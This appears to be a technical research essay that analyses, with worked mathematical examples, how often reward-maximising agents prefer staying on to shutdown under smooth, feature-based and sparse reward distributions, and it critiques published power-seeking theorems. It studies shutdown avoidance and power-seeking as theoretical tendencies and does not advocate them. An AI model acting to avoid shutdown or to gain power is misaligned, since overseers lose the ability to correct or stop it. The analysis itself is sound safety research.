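The agent's horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so it can travel a distance of about v/(1 − γ) in that time. If γ = 0.9 and the agent moves a hundredth of a length scale per step, this distance is a tenth of a length scale, and POWER is at most 0.08 standard deviations. With independent rewards, the same agent would have a POWER of at least 0.85, because it could choose between its own cell and the two next to it.

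The preference for keeping options open therefore nearly vanishes when all the states within the agent's reach lie well inside one length scale. The preference can return if the agent is more patient. At γ = 0.999, the same agent can travel ten length scales within its horizon, and the bound is no longer useful.

Patience does little to favour staying on when an agent is confined to a small area. Suppose an average-reward agent can either shut down, with an independent normal reward, or settle anywhere on a strip a tenth of a length scale long. Staying on is optimal about 51 per cent of the time, whether the strip has two cells or two million. Subtracting a tenth of a standard deviation from the reward for staying on lowers this to about 48 per cent.

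### When shutdown lies among the alternatives

Shutdown may also be a point in the same space as the other outcomes. For example, a heating controller leaves a room at 20 degrees if someone switches it off, but can hold it at 19 or 21 degrees if it keeps running. Suppose its goal depends only on the final temperature, with a length scale of ten degrees, so neighbouring outcomes are a tenth of a length scale apart.

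Shutdown is optimal less than 3 per cent of the time with these smooth rewards, compared with a third of the time if rewards were IID. Nearly every smooth reward function is close to a straight line over such a short range, so reward either rises or falls steadily with temperature, and the middle temperature is hardly ever best. With a length scale of one degree, the reward peaks in the middle more often, and shutdown is optimal 23 per cent of the time.

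If the running controller can instead choose between 21 and 22 degrees, shutdown is at one end of the range, and with the longer length scale it is optimal 49 per cent of the time. Adding more temperatures between 20 and 22 hardly changes this percentage.

All three outcomes have the same mean and variance in every version of the example, yet the chance that shutdown is optimal ranges from 3 to 49 per cent. This chance depends on whether running lets the agent move in both directions from the shutdown outcome or only in one, which counting the alternatives would not reveal.

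When shutdown lies in the middle, smoothness makes the agent more likely to prefer staying on but weakens that preference. The controller would gain only 0.08 standard deviations on average from avoiding the middle temperature, compared with 0.56 under independent rewards. A small incentive would usually make it accept shutdown.

### Agents that have to roam

So far the agents have looked for one good state and stayed there, but some tasks require the agent to keep moving. A cleaning robot, for example, may have to spend its time evenly across the whole floor of a room.

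Suppose a robot must choose between two rooms with 100 states each and then spend equal time in every state of the chosen room. The difference between its two visit distributions is 1/100 at every state in one room and −1/100 at every state in the other. If the rewards are IID, D² = 200 · (1/100)² = 0.02, and the gain from choosing a room is only 0.056 standard deviations, because high and low rewards average out and the rooms end up with similar averages. If each room has a single random reward that all its states share, D² = 2 and the gain is 0.56, ten times as much. Even a correlation of 0.1 between states in the same room, with none between rooms, raises the gain from 0.056 to 0.19.

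If we add a shutdown state whose reward is independent of the others and has the same variance, the same correlation can weaken one agent's preference for staying on and strengthen another's.

| How often staying on is optimal | IID rewards | One shared reward per room |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that can settle in the best spot | 99.5% | 67% |
| Agent that has to roam evenly | 52% | 67% |

The settler loses most of its 200 chances to beat shutdown when the rewards in a room become alike. The roamer never had those chances, because under IID rewards both rooms are close to average for it, and shutdown beats them whenever its reward is noticeably above average. Correlation makes the rooms' average rewards vary more, so each room has a real chance of beating shutdown.

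Too much smoothness removes the roamer's gain as well, because eventually the two rooms become alike. To see the whole range, let an agent hover around one of two points 4 metres apart on a line, with its position normally distributed around the chosen point with a standard deviation of 1 metre. With a squared-exponential kernel, the average correlation between two moments spent around the same point is

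A = ℓ/√(ℓ² + 2),

and between moments spent around different points it is A · exp(−8/(ℓ² + 2)). The expected gain is the square root of the difference between these two averages divided by π.

| Length scale (metres) | Expected gain from choosing a point |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 0.04 |

The gain is largest when the length scale is long enough for rewards around each point to be correlated, but short enough for rewards at the two points to differ. Greater smoothness makes options more valuable to such an agent up to that length scale, and less valuable beyond it.

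### Smooth reward priors in reinforcement learning

Researchers in zero-shot reinforcement learning also need a distribution over reward functions. They aim to train an agent without any reward, so that it can later pursue whatever reward function it is given. How well it performs depends on which reward functions those are, and nobody knows them in advance. One earlier method drew reward functions from random neural networks. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) shows how to optimise expected performance directly for several simpler distributions, including one where rewards are independent across states and one where they vary smoothly.

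The independent process is white noise, in which each state's reward is a separate normal draw with variance 1/ρ(s), where ρ(s) is the share of the training data that comes from state s. The rewards are therefore IID only if the data cover all states equally. Otherwise, states that are rare in the data have more variable rewards and are more likely to have the highest or lowest reward.

The smooth one, which Ollivier calls the Dirichlet prior, makes a reward function r less likely the larger this quantity is:

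E[(r(sₜ) − r(sₜ₊₁))²] + α E[r(s)²].

The averages are over the training data, so the first term penalises differences in reward between consecutive states. States count as close if they are one step apart, so no separate measure of distance is needed. The small constant α keeps the overall level of the rewards from being arbitrary.

α also sets a length scale. In a long corridor with data from a random walk, the correlation between two cells is multiplied by q for each step between them, where q + 1/q = 2 + α. For α = 0.01, q is about 0.90, and the correlation drops to 1/e after ten steps.

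These rewards are rougher than those from a squared-exponential kernel. A choice between two neighbouring cells in the corridor is worth 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.04 under a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of ten steps. The roughness matters even more in two dimensions. If you drop the α term and fix the rewards at the edge of a square grid at zero, the random-walk version of this prior becomes the discrete Gaussian free field, the subject of *Extrema of the two-dimensional Discrete Gaussian Free Field*. By a standard result, the field's maximum, measured in standard deviations of a reward near the centre, grows at the same leading rate as the maximum of equally many independent draws. Dividing a floor more finely therefore keeps adding POWER under this prior, even though adjacent cells have increasingly similar rewards. POWER levels off only if the kernel is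 smooth enough for the number of dimensions.

Ollivier considers an agent that can go anywhere, cares about the far future and can summarise a reward function in only one number. Under any of his normal priors, the agent's best strategy is to look at the rewards of two states and go to the better one. With the Dirichlet prior, the two states should be far apart, because the agent would learn little more from the reward of a nearby state. Distant options were worth more in the first table for the same reason.

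He also derives the averaging effect for white noise. The variance of a policy's return is smallest when the policy spreads its visits in the same proportions as the data, and largest when it concentrates them on a few rare states. His paper contains no experiments and isn't about power-seeking, but it shows that smooth reward distributions are practical to train with, so someone could use them to test the predictions above. Ollivier doubts that Gaussian priors match the tasks people care about, and recommends mixing them with other priors.

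### POWER maps of gridworlds

The most detailed computations of POWER on gridworlds use IID rewards. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, placed two agents in a maze of 31 cells. One represents a human and first learns an optimal policy for each of many sampled reward functions, as if it were alone in the maze. The other represents a powerful AI system and then learns its own optimal policies while the human's policies stay fixed. A state is a pair of positions, which gives 961 states. Each agent's reward in each state is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of its rewards in other states and of the other agent's rewards.

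At a discount rate of 0.1, the human's POWER was 0.680 in one state where the AI stood in a corridor, and 0.653 when the AI stood at a junction instead and the human stayed in the same place. Across all states, the two agents' POWERs had a correlation of −0.54, so states that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. With patient agents (γ = 0.99), the correlation was −0.32. When the experimenters forbade the agents to share a cell, the correlation was −0.45 at both discount rates. The patient AI could now trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and its POWER was highest when it was about to be able to do so.

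The first two correlations depend heavily on the reward distribution. In those runs the agents could pass through each other, so they affected each other only through rewards. When the AI moved by one cell, the human faced a new set of independent rewards, as the two experimenters explain in a footnote. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own position, the human's POWER would have depended only on the human's cell and the AI's only on the AI's, so the correlation across all 961 pairs would have been exactly zero. Rewards that changed smoothly and slowly with the other agent's position would presumably give a correlation somewhere in between. The trapping result depends less on the reward distribution, because a blocked corridor restricts the human's movement under any distribution, although how much this harms the human still depends on how different the cells are.

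Harris and simonsdsuo list other reward distributions as future work, and mention sparse and power-law rewards but not smooth ones. No POWER map for smooth rewards seems to exist, but one is easy to calculate for a single agent that looks only one step ahead. In an earlier part of the same series, an agent with γ = 0.01 had its highest POWER at the junctions of the maze. The following table compares positions for an agent with γ close to 0 that can stay put or move to an adjacent cell. The rewards are normally distributed, and in the smooth case adjacent cells are a tenth of a length scale apart.

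| Position | Cells within one step | POWER, IID rewards | POWER, smooth rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 2 | 0.56 | 0.040 |
| Bend in a corridor | 3 | 0.85 | 0.068 |
| Straight corridor | 3 | 0.85 | 0.080 |
| T-junction | 4 | 1.03 | 0.096 |

Junctions still rank highest and dead ends lowest, but moving from a dead end to a junction now gains the agent only 0.06 standard deviations instead of 0.47, so it would give up much less to get there. Bends and straight corridors now differ too, even though both offer three cells. In a straight corridor the agent can move in opposite directions, so if the reward falls one way it almost certainly rises the other, whereas at a bend it may fall both ways.

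## Rewards built from a few shared features

Over short distances, a smooth reward function is almost a sloping plane. Reward changes by a fixed amount for each step east and by another for each step north, so the agent's choices depend on only two numbers, however many cells the floor has. Many goals that people write down similarly depend on only a few quantities. A warehouse operator might reward a robot for each parcel it delivers, penalize it for each one it breaks, and ignore everything else.

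### Weights and feature totals

A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as the number of parcels delivered. A feature-based reward is a weighted sum of such properties:

R(s) = w₁x₁(s) + … + wₖxₖ(s),

where xⱼ(s) is the value of feature j in state s and wⱼ is its weight. The environment determines the features, and the weights express the goal. Turner and Tadepalli's example of Montezuma's Revenge shows how much this narrows the choice of goals. A reward function over all the game's screens can give any screen any number, and a typical one would look like random noise to a person. A reward that only counts keys, swords, torches and amulets has four adjustable numbers.

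If the weights are random, the rewards of different states are strongly correlated. Suppose the weights are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance between the rewards of states s and t is then x(s)·x(t), the dot product of their feature vectors, and the correlation is the cosine of the angle between those vectors. States with the same features always have the same reward, and states with opposite features have opposite rewards. With two features, the rewards of two states determine all the others, provided that the two states' feature vectors don't lie along the same line. IID rewards are the special case in which every state has its own feature and the weights are IID.

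For given weights, a policy's value depends only on its total for each feature. If the policy's visit distribution is f, its total for feature j is Xⱼ = Σ f(s)xⱼ(s), and its value is w₁X₁ + … + wₖXₖ. Two policies with the same totals therefore have the same value for every choice of weights. If an average-reward agent ends in an absorbing state, its totals per step are the features of that state.

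Having few features limits how much a large menu can be worth. Suppose the weights are normal and every option's reward has standard deviation 1, so that every option's feature vector has length 1. The best possible option's vector points in the same direction as the weights, and its reward equals the length of the weight vector, which averages 1.25 with two features and 3.08 with ten. A million options that differ in only two features are therefore worth, on average, at most 1.25 standard deviations more than a typical one, compared with about 4.9 for a million independent rewards.

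### Only corners can win

Each option corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its feature totals. A rubber band stretched around all the points would enclose their convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the options. An option is a corner of the hull if it isn't a weighted average of the others.

Only corners can be uniquely optimal. If an option's totals are a weighted average of other options' totals, its value is the same weighted average of their values. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so at least one of those other options is at least as good. If an option is a corner, a straight line can separate it from all the others (with more than two features, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent). Weights that point at right angles to this line, towards the corner, make it strictly best.

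The closest published basis for this argument is a definition that Turner and Tadepalli take from the 2021 paper. An option is non-dominated if some reward function makes it strictly better than all the others. Their options are visit distributions, and they allow any reward function. Fewer options are non-dominated when rewards must be weighted sums of a few features.

Doubling all the weights doesn't change which option is best, so only their direction matters. If the weights are independent normal draws with mean zero and equal variance, every direction is equally likely. An option's optimality probability is then the share of directions for which its corner is best. With two features, this share is the angle through which the rubber band turns at the corner, divided by 360 degrees, so options at sharp corners are more likely to be optimal than options at blunt ones.

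### Where shutdown lies among the features

Suppose a robot controls the light and temperature of a room and maximises average reward. If it keeps running, it can make the room brighter or dimmer and warmer or cooler, which gives four options with features (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The reward's weights on these two features point in a uniformly random direction.

If the room goes to (0, 0) when the robot shuts down, shutdown is the average of the four running options, so it is never optimal. Each running option is optimal 25 per cent of the time.

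Now suppose that the building turns on extra lights whenever the robot is off, which puts shutdown at (2, 0). Shutdown beats (1, 1) when w₁ > w₂, and it beats (1, −1) when w₁ > −w₂. Whenever both hold, it also beats the two dimmer options. The weights must therefore point within 45 degrees of the first axis, which covers 90 of the 360 degrees, so shutdown is optimal 25 per cent of the time. At a general position (a, 0) with a > 1,

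P(shutdown is optimal) = arctan(a − 1)/180°.

| Position of shutdown | Shutdown is optimal |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | never |
| (1.5, 0) | 15% |
| (2, 0) | 25% |
| (3, 0) | 35% |
| (10, 0) | 46% |

With IID rewards, the figure would be 20 per cent in every row. Shutdown's position in feature space matters much more here than the number of alternatives. Adding a million running options inside the square would not change any number in the table, but adding one at (3, 0) would lower shutdown's chance at (2, 0) from 25 per cent to zero.

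The limit of one half on shutdown's chances applies here too, because opposite weights are equally likely and reverse every comparison.

Counting options does give the right answer on average if you know nothing about the layout. Suppose there are a hundred outcomes, including shutdown, and each has two features drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. On average, about nine of the hundred are corners. Shutdown is therefore not a corner in about 91 per cent of layouts, and in those it is never optimal. In the rest, it is optimal about 11 per cent of the time on average. The overall average is one per cent, the same as under IID rewards, but it describes few individual layouts well.

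The percentages also depend on the units. If we measure temperature in units a tenth as large and keep the same distribution of weights, temperature dominates most goals, and shutdown at (2, 0) is optimal only 3 per cent of the time. But changing the units can't turn a corner into an interior point, or an interior point into a corner. Shutdown at (0, 0) is therefore never strictly best under any distribution of weights, whereas the 25 per cent figure depends on the distribution.

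### When every goal avoids shutdown

Tarsney proves a result of this strong kind for agents that choose between sets of lotteries over finitely many outcomes. One set lies strictly inside another if you can shift the probabilities of any lottery in the smaller set slightly in any direction and still have a lottery in the larger set. A random agent then chooses the larger set with probability 1 (his second proposition).

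The proof starts with the best lottery in the smaller set. This lottery lies strictly inside the larger set, so it gives every outcome some probability. The agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes, so it prefers some outcome to another. Moving a little probability from the worse outcome to the better one raises expected utility, and the new lottery still belongs to the larger set if the change is small enough.

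Under the weaker condition that the larger set merely contains the smaller one, many agents may be indifferent between them. Under the stronger condition here, every agent with any preferences strictly gains from the larger set, so it will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. Tarsney uses this to answer Gallow's complaint that some definitions of power make it a tautology that power is useful. The propositions are elementary, but they show when an agent would give something up for power. Tarsney suggests that acquiring money, energy or computing power, which can help with almost any goal, might give an agent a strictly larger set, though he says this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

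The condition is hard to satisfy when each outcome has its own utility. The running example doesn't satisfy it, because shutting down leads to one outcome with certainty, and a certain outcome can't lie strictly inside any set of lotteries. Tarsney's argument about survival can avoid this problem if the world could still turn out in various ways after the agent is destroyed. Even then, the proposition fails if the resulting lottery lies on the boundary of what the surviving agent could achieve.

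With features, the condition becomes much easier to meet. Suppose shutdown's totals x₀ lie strictly inside the convex hull of the totals that the agent could achieve by staying on. For any weights w that aren't all zero, moving a short enough distance ε from x₀ in the direction of w stays inside the hull and raises the value by ε times the length of w. The highest value in the hull is at a corner, and every corner is a running option, so some running option beats shutdown.

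This holds for every non-zero choice of weights, including those that ignore all but one feature, so it doesn't require a probability distribution over goals. It also requires few options, since three can surround a point when there are two features, and eleven can when there are ten.

The same argument gives a lower limit on how much the agent loses by shutting down. If a ball of radius ρ around x₀ fits inside the hull, shutdown is worse than the best running option by at least ρ times the length of w. This loss can be small for many goals even when every goal favours staying on. When the robot's shutdown lies at (0, 0), for example, the exact loss is |w₁| + |w₂|, which averages about 1.6 for standard normal weights. A bonus of 1 for shutting down would make shutdown optimal for 27 per cent of draws of the weights, and a bonus of 2 would do so for 71 per cent.

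### How realistic is it for shutdown to lie inside?

Shutdown lies strictly inside the convex hull of the running options' feature values whenever a running agent can raise and lower each feature without changing the others. If the features move together, being able to raise and lower each one isn't enough to guarantee this. Suppose an AI system that manages a steel industry can expand it, which adds 1 unit of steel and 1.5 units of pollution relative to shutdown, or contract it, which removes 1 unit of steel and 0.5 units of pollution. With a weight of 1 on steel and −1 on pollution, both running options score −0.5 and shutdown scores 0, so shutdown is best. The same is true for about 8 per cent of all weight directions.

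Some features also distinguish shutdown by definition. For example, a running robot uses electricity, so no mixture of running options uses as little as shutdown. If goals can depend on such a feature, shutdown is always a corner, although it may still rarely be optimal.

To see how rarely, give the robot with shutdown at (0, 0) a third feature that equals h when it is off and zero when it is running. Shutdown is now the tip of a pyramid that has the four running options as its base. For random weight directions,

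P(shutdown is optimal) = (1/π) · arcsin(h²/(2 + h²)).

| Height of the pyramid, h | Shutdown is optimal |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 10 | 44% |

A complete list of features would probably always include one that reaches an extreme only when the agent is shut down, so it is unlikely that every possible goal favours staying on. But nearly all goals will favour it if they put little weight on such features compared with the ones that a running agent can push in any direction.

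A designer can try to create the opposite situation by penalising impact. Suppose a warehouse robot can shut down and score 0 for both output and disruption, work cautiously and score 1 for each, or work ambitiously and score 2 for output and 3 for disruption. The designer gives output a positive weight and disruption a negative one. If all directions of the weight vector with those signs are equally likely, shutdown is optimal 50 per cent of the time, cautious work about 20 per cent and ambitious work about 30 per cent.

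The robot prefers shutdown exactly when the penalty for a unit of disruption is larger than the reward for a unit of output. A penalty that large also keeps the robot from working, so a designer who wants any work done has to choose a smaller one, and the robot then prefers to stay on. A low-impact feature can make a robot willing to accept shutdown in general, but in this example it does so only by making the robot unwilling to work.

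Whether shutdown can be optimal also depends on how impact is defined. If the feature measures all disruption in the warehouse, not just what the robot causes, a running robot may be able to lower the disruption score by preventing accidents that would otherwise happen. Suppose it can do this without reducing output, so that this option scores 0 for output and −1 for disruption. The option then beats shutdown for every negative weight on disruption, so shutdown is never optimal for the goals the designer is considering.

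### Swapping weights instead of rewards

The majority results for permuted states don't carry over directly to feature-based rewards, because the same features usually can't produce the rearranged rewards. In the room example, weights of 2 and 1 give the four running options rewards of 3, 1, −1 and −3. Opposite corners have opposite rewards whatever the weights, so the features can produce only 8 of the 24 possible arrangements of these rewards.

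Turner and Tadepalli avoid this problem by permuting the weights. They treat a training process as a function that takes a list of weights and returns the probabilities of different kinds of behaviour. Let A and B be two kinds of behaviour, such as staying in a room and leaving it. The process is "simply retargetable" from A to B if one fixed permutation turns every list of weights that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. Then, in each orbit (the set of all reorderings of a list), at least as many lists make B more likely as make A more likely.

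To get a majority of at least n to one, they require n permutations that meet three conditions:

- Each permutation turns every list in the orbit that favours A into one that favours B.
- The permuted lists are all among the ones under consideration.
- Two different permutations never produce the same list, even if they start from different lists that favour A.

The paper's main example is the game Montezuma's Revenge, which starts in a room with a key. The agent's reward depends only on the items it holds at the end of the episode. If it stays in the first room, it can finish with a key or with nothing. If training lets it explore three more rooms, it can also finish with a sword, or with both a sword and a key.

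Turner and Tadepalli assume that the weights are positive and all different. A sword and a key together are then always worth more than a key alone, so an agent that reliably finds the best inventory would always leave the first room. Their own case for leaving is weaker. They argue that if the trained agent stays, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping the two weights makes it leave to get the sword. The swap only matters for an agent that settles for one item.

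If weights can also be negative, the corner argument covers all four inventories. They form the corners of a square when plotted by their numbers of keys and swords, so each is best a quarter of the time if the weight direction is random. Two of them include a sword, so the agent has to leave the room for half of all goals. For another quarter, holding only the key is best, and for the last quarter, holding nothing is best.

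When the agent can explore the whole level, it can also finish with only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the key's weight with that of the sword, torch or amulet gives three suitable permutations. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that in each orbit, at least three times as many lists favour leaving as staying. They state this for all weights, but their proof covers only positive ones.

The restriction matters for agents that learn by trial and error. If every item has a negative weight, the best inventory is an empty one, which the agent can have without leaving the first room. Swapping the weights leaves them all negative. The idealised agent in the proof still tends to leave, but only because it picks at random among all the screens that show an empty inventory, most of which lie beyond the first room, whereas a learning agent gets no reward for going there. Turner and Tadepalli exclude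 the case where all weights are zero, because swapping zeros changes nothing and an agent that gets no reward tends to stay where it starts.

Turner and Tadepalli infer the contrast between DQN and Go-Explore in this game from published experiments, and don't train either algorithm with different weights. DQN scored zero in those experiments, so it never got the key, and any reward based on items would have been zero throughout training, whatever the weights.

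### When swapping weights fails

The swap works only if relabelling the features turns what the agent can achieve on the smaller side into something it can achieve on the larger side. If the room robot's shutdown is at (2, 0), swapping light and temperature turns it into (0, 2). None of the four running options has those features, so the theorem doesn't apply. It would apply if there were a fifth running option at (0, 2). Shutdown could then be strictly best only if w₁ > w₂, and swapping the weights would make the fifth option better than shutdown.

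If shutdown is at (0, 0), swapping the features leaves it there, so the theorem applies only if a running option has exactly the same totals. The room robot has no such option, but every goal still favours staying on because shutdown lies strictly inside the square. In the warehouse, shutdown at (0, 0) lies outside the range of the working options. If the weights on output and disruption are −1 and −2, shutdown is best, and it remains best when the weights are swapped, so every goal in that orbit favours shutdown.

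The permuted weights also have to be ones that a designer might use. Someone who programs a game-playing agent could value swords above keys or the reverse. But a warehouse operator who wants more output and less disruption would never swap the two weights, since that would reward the robot for causing disruption and penalise it for working. If you consider only goals that reward output and penalise disruption, the swapped goal is not in the set, and the theorem doesn't show that most of them favour staying on.

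Features can also be too coarse to distinguish the agent's options. If goals depend only on whether the agent is on or off, a thousand outcomes in which it stays on all have the same features. When the weights on "on" and "off" are exchangeable and never equal, exactly half of all goals favour shutdown.

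## Sparse rewards

A reward function can be sparse because it is zero in nearly every state or because it depends on only a few features, and neither implies the other. If a robot earns a point whenever a lamp is on, its reward depends on one feature, but it may earn that point in half of all states. If it earns a point only when a thousand dominoes stand in one exact pattern, it is rewarded in very few states, but its reward depends on every domino. When few states carry a reward, most agents are indifferent to shutdown. When few features count, the chance that an agent prefers shutdown depends mainly on whether the shutdown state has an extreme value on one of them. These results again come from applying ordinary probability to the published definitions, and no power-seeking paper seems to include them.

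### Rewards in one state out of a hundred

Suppose an average-reward agent can shut down or settle in one of ten other absorbing states. Each of the eleven states independently has a reward of 1 with probability 0.01 and a reward of 0 otherwise.

- Staying on is strictly better if shutdown has reward 0 and at least one running option has reward 1. The probability is 0.99 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰), or 9.5 per cent.
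- Shutdown is strictly better if it has reward 1 and all ten running options have reward 0. The probability is 0.01 × 0.99¹⁰, or 0.9 per cent.
- In the remaining 89.6 per cent of cases the agent is indifferent, nearly always because all eleven states are worth nothing to it.

These rewards are still IID, so the symmetry between states is intact. Among agents with a strict preference, those that favour staying on outnumber the others by about 10.5 to 1. For m running options and a probability q that a state has no reward, the ratio is

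1 + 1/q + 1/q² + … + 1/q^(m−1).

Each of the m terms is at least 1, so the ratio never falls below m. Sparse rewards therefore don't weaken the majority among agents that care about the choice, but they can make such agents rare.

| Running options | Staying on strictly better | Shutdown strictly better | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | 0.9% | 89.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.4% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99% | under 0.0001% | 1% |

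With continuous IID rewards, going from ten options to a hundred raises the chance of staying on only from 91 to 99 per cent. With sparse rewards, it raises the chance from 9.5 to 63 per cent, because an agent that wants something rare needs many options before one of them is likely to provide it. The intermediate state's POWER, which for a farsighted agent equals the chance that at least one running option has a reward, rises from 0.096 to 0.63.

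### What to do about ties

With ten running options, the answer to "how often is shutdown optimal?" depends almost entirely on how you treat ties.

| Treatment of ties | Shutdown | Staying on |
|---|---|---|
| Count only strict preferences | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| Count every action that is among the best | 90.5% | 99.1% |
| Flip a coin between the two actions | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Pick at random among the best final states | 9.1% | 90.9% |
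| Add a tiny bonus for shutting down | 90.5% | 9.5% |

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* defines optimality probability so that a tie counts for both actions, as in the second row. Under that definition, staying on is optimal for most of these reward functions, and shutting down is also optimal for most of them.

The paper's definition of "most" ignores ties. Suppose a reward function gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest, in a world of 1,000 states where the agent can still end up in only eleven. Its orbit contains 1,000 reward functions, one for each state where the reward could go. Ten favour staying on, one favours shutdown and 989 favour neither. The orbit satisfies the theorem, and even the stronger version with a ten-to-one majority, although almost 99 per cent of its members are indifferent. Thorstad describes the theorem's aim as showing that "in some sense" most reward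 functions treat keeping options open as conducive to power. In this example, "most" can only mean most of the reward functions that are not indifferent.

Turner and Tadepalli define a rule that matches the fourth row, in which the chance of choosing a set equals the share of the best options in it. The agent is still running in ten of the eleven final states, so by symmetry it stays on with probability exactly 10/11. Adding a tiny IID reward from a continuous distribution to every state has the same effect. The familiar 10/11 then comes mostly from agents that would gain almost nothing by staying on.

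Tarsney's non-uniformity condition excludes agents that are indifferent between all outcomes. If the eleven final states are the only outcomes, this removes nearly all the ties, and about 91 per cent of the remaining agents stay on. But his condition covers every possible outcome, including those the agent can't reach from where it is. In the world of 1,000 states, an agent that wants one of the 989 states out of reach passes his test and still has no preference about shutdown. If such agents flip a coin, as he assumes, staying on wins only 50.5 per cent of the time. (His regularity condition rules out rewards that can only be 0 or 1, but mixing in a small chance of uniformly distributed utilities satisfies it and hardly changes the figure.)

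The last row shows that a small bonus is enough to make an indifferent agent shut down. A bonus of 0.01 for shutting down lowers the chance of staying on to 9.5 per cent. Raising the bonus to 0.9 has no further effect, because every agent that still prefers to stay on gains a full unit of reward by doing so. With rewards uniform between 0 and 1, a bonus of 0.01 lowers the chance only from 91 to 90 per cent, but a bonus of 0.9 lowers it to 4 per cent.

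Ties also make behaviour hard to interpret. If a coin-flipping agent in the first example accepts shutdown, there is only a 2 per cent chance that it strictly preferred to. Its acceptance is therefore weak evidence of what it will do once a state it wants comes within reach. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) reports a related effect in a gridworld. As the goal region grew from one square to as many as four, making the task easier, an optimal policy scored lower on a measure of how strongly it appeared to pursue the true reward. The policy went to the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour fitted a narrower goal even better than the true one.

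### Rare penalties

Now suppose each state has a reward of −1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Staying on is strictly better only if shutdown has a penalty and at least one running option doesn't, which happens about 1 per cent of the time. Shutdown is strictly better only if it has no penalty and all ten running options do, which has a probability of about 1 in 10²⁰. In the other 99 per cent of cases, both actions are equally good.

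The agent now strictly prefers staying on about 10¹⁸ times as often as it strictly prefers shutdown, yet shutdown is among the best choices 99 per cent of the time. Extra running options barely increase how often staying on is strictly better, because an agent that only wants to avoid something bad needs just one acceptable alternative. Staying on is strictly better 0.99 per cent of the time with one running option, and adding more cannot raise this above 1 per cent.

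The result changes if the agent can't settle in one state. Suppose each running option is a job that repeatedly takes a robot through 500 states that no other job uses. A job avoids every penalty with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7 per cent. Shutdown is strictly better 93 per cent of the time, staying on is strictly better 1 per cent of the time, and the robot is indifferent the other 6 per cent. If we replace the rare penalties with rare rewards, staying on is strictly better 99 per cent of the time, because at least one job almost certainly passes through a state with a reward.

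The rewards are IID in both versions, so the reversal comes from their skew. Under rare rewards, as under exponential ones, a single certain state usually has a lower reward than the average over many states. Rare penalties are skewed the other way, so the single state's reward is usually higher. This doesn't contradict the theorems about permuted rewards, because a tour of 500 states isn't a copy of a single shutdown state.

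### When only a few features count

In the earlier example of the robot that controls light and temperature, the running options are at (±1, ±1). If shutdown is at (1.2, 0), the building is slightly brighter with the robot off than the robot can make it. Shutdown is then best when the weights point within about 11 degrees of the positive brightness axis, which happens about 6 per cent of the time if their direction is random.

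Suppose instead that only one feature counts, and its weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. The robot now has one of four equally likely goals: brighter, dimmer, warmer or cooler. Shutdown is best only when the goal is brighter, so it is optimal 25 per cent of the time.

When a goal has a single non-zero weight, the best state is the one with the most or the least of one feature. If that feature isn't temperature, shutdown's middling temperature doesn't lower its reward. When both features have non-zero weights, a running robot can make up for slightly less light by choosing the better temperature.

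The difference grows with the number of features. Suppose there are ten, the running options include every combination of 1 and −1, and shutdown scores 1.2 on the first feature and 0 on the others. Suppose also that the weights on the features that count point in a random direction. Shutdown is then optimal 5 per cent of the time if one random feature counts, 1.3 per cent if two random features count, and less than one time in ten billion if all ten count.

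Sparsity can also make shutdown optimal less often. If shutdown has feature values (0.9, 0.9) and the running options have (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), shutdown is optimal for 21 per cent of weight directions, because it does well on both features at once. If the reward depends on only one feature, some running option always does better, so shutdown is never optimal.

Ties return when shutdown only equals the best running score. At (1, 0), shutdown matches the two brightest running options, so a robot rewarded only for brightness is indifferent. This is likely for features with a natural limit. A warehouse robot rewarded only for not breaking parcels can't do better than zero breakages, which it achieves by shutting down. If it can also keep running without breaking anything, it is indifferent, but if running always involves some risk of a breakage, it strictly prefers shutdown.

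### Experiments with sparse random rewards

Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments*, compared optimal policies for random rewards with policies chosen at random. They generated 10,000 environments, each with ten states, four actions per state and a discount rate of 0.9. One action in each state let the agent stay put. In half of the environments, they gave random rewards to some of the transitions between states, set the rest to zero and solved for an optimal policy. The number of rewarded transitions was equally likely to be anything from one to all of them. In the other half, they picked a policy at random. They then tested whether a classifier could tell the two kinds of policy apart without seeing the rewards.

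The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed put, followed by how many states it could reach in one step from the states it visited. Optimal policies stayed put less often and visited better-connected states. The three researchers say, "with weak confidence", that this is what you would expect if optimal policies preserve options.

The pattern was roughly the same when every transition had a random reward, and the classifier could not reliably distinguish the sparse version from the dense one. This comparison is weak evidence about very sparse rewards, since on average half of the transitions in the sparse version still had a reward. The comparison with random policies is also weak evidence of a preference for options, because a random policy stays put in at least a quarter of states on average, while an agent with almost any goal has to move to reach it.

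Xu, Ngo and Soto also say that with a single rewarded transition, most policies won't be optimal for any such reward function in a well-connected environment. This is true if the reward is positive. But their rewards range from −1 to 1, and if the single reward is negative, every policy that never takes the penalised transition is optimal. With four actions per state, that is three-quarters of all policies.

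In a further test, they replaced the fixed transitions with random probabilities and solved for 10,000 reward functions. No policy appeared more than three times, and making the rewards sparser did not concentrate the results on fewer policies. If these environments were the same size as the others, they allowed about a million policies, so 10,000 draws would have revealed only a strong tendency towards particular policies.

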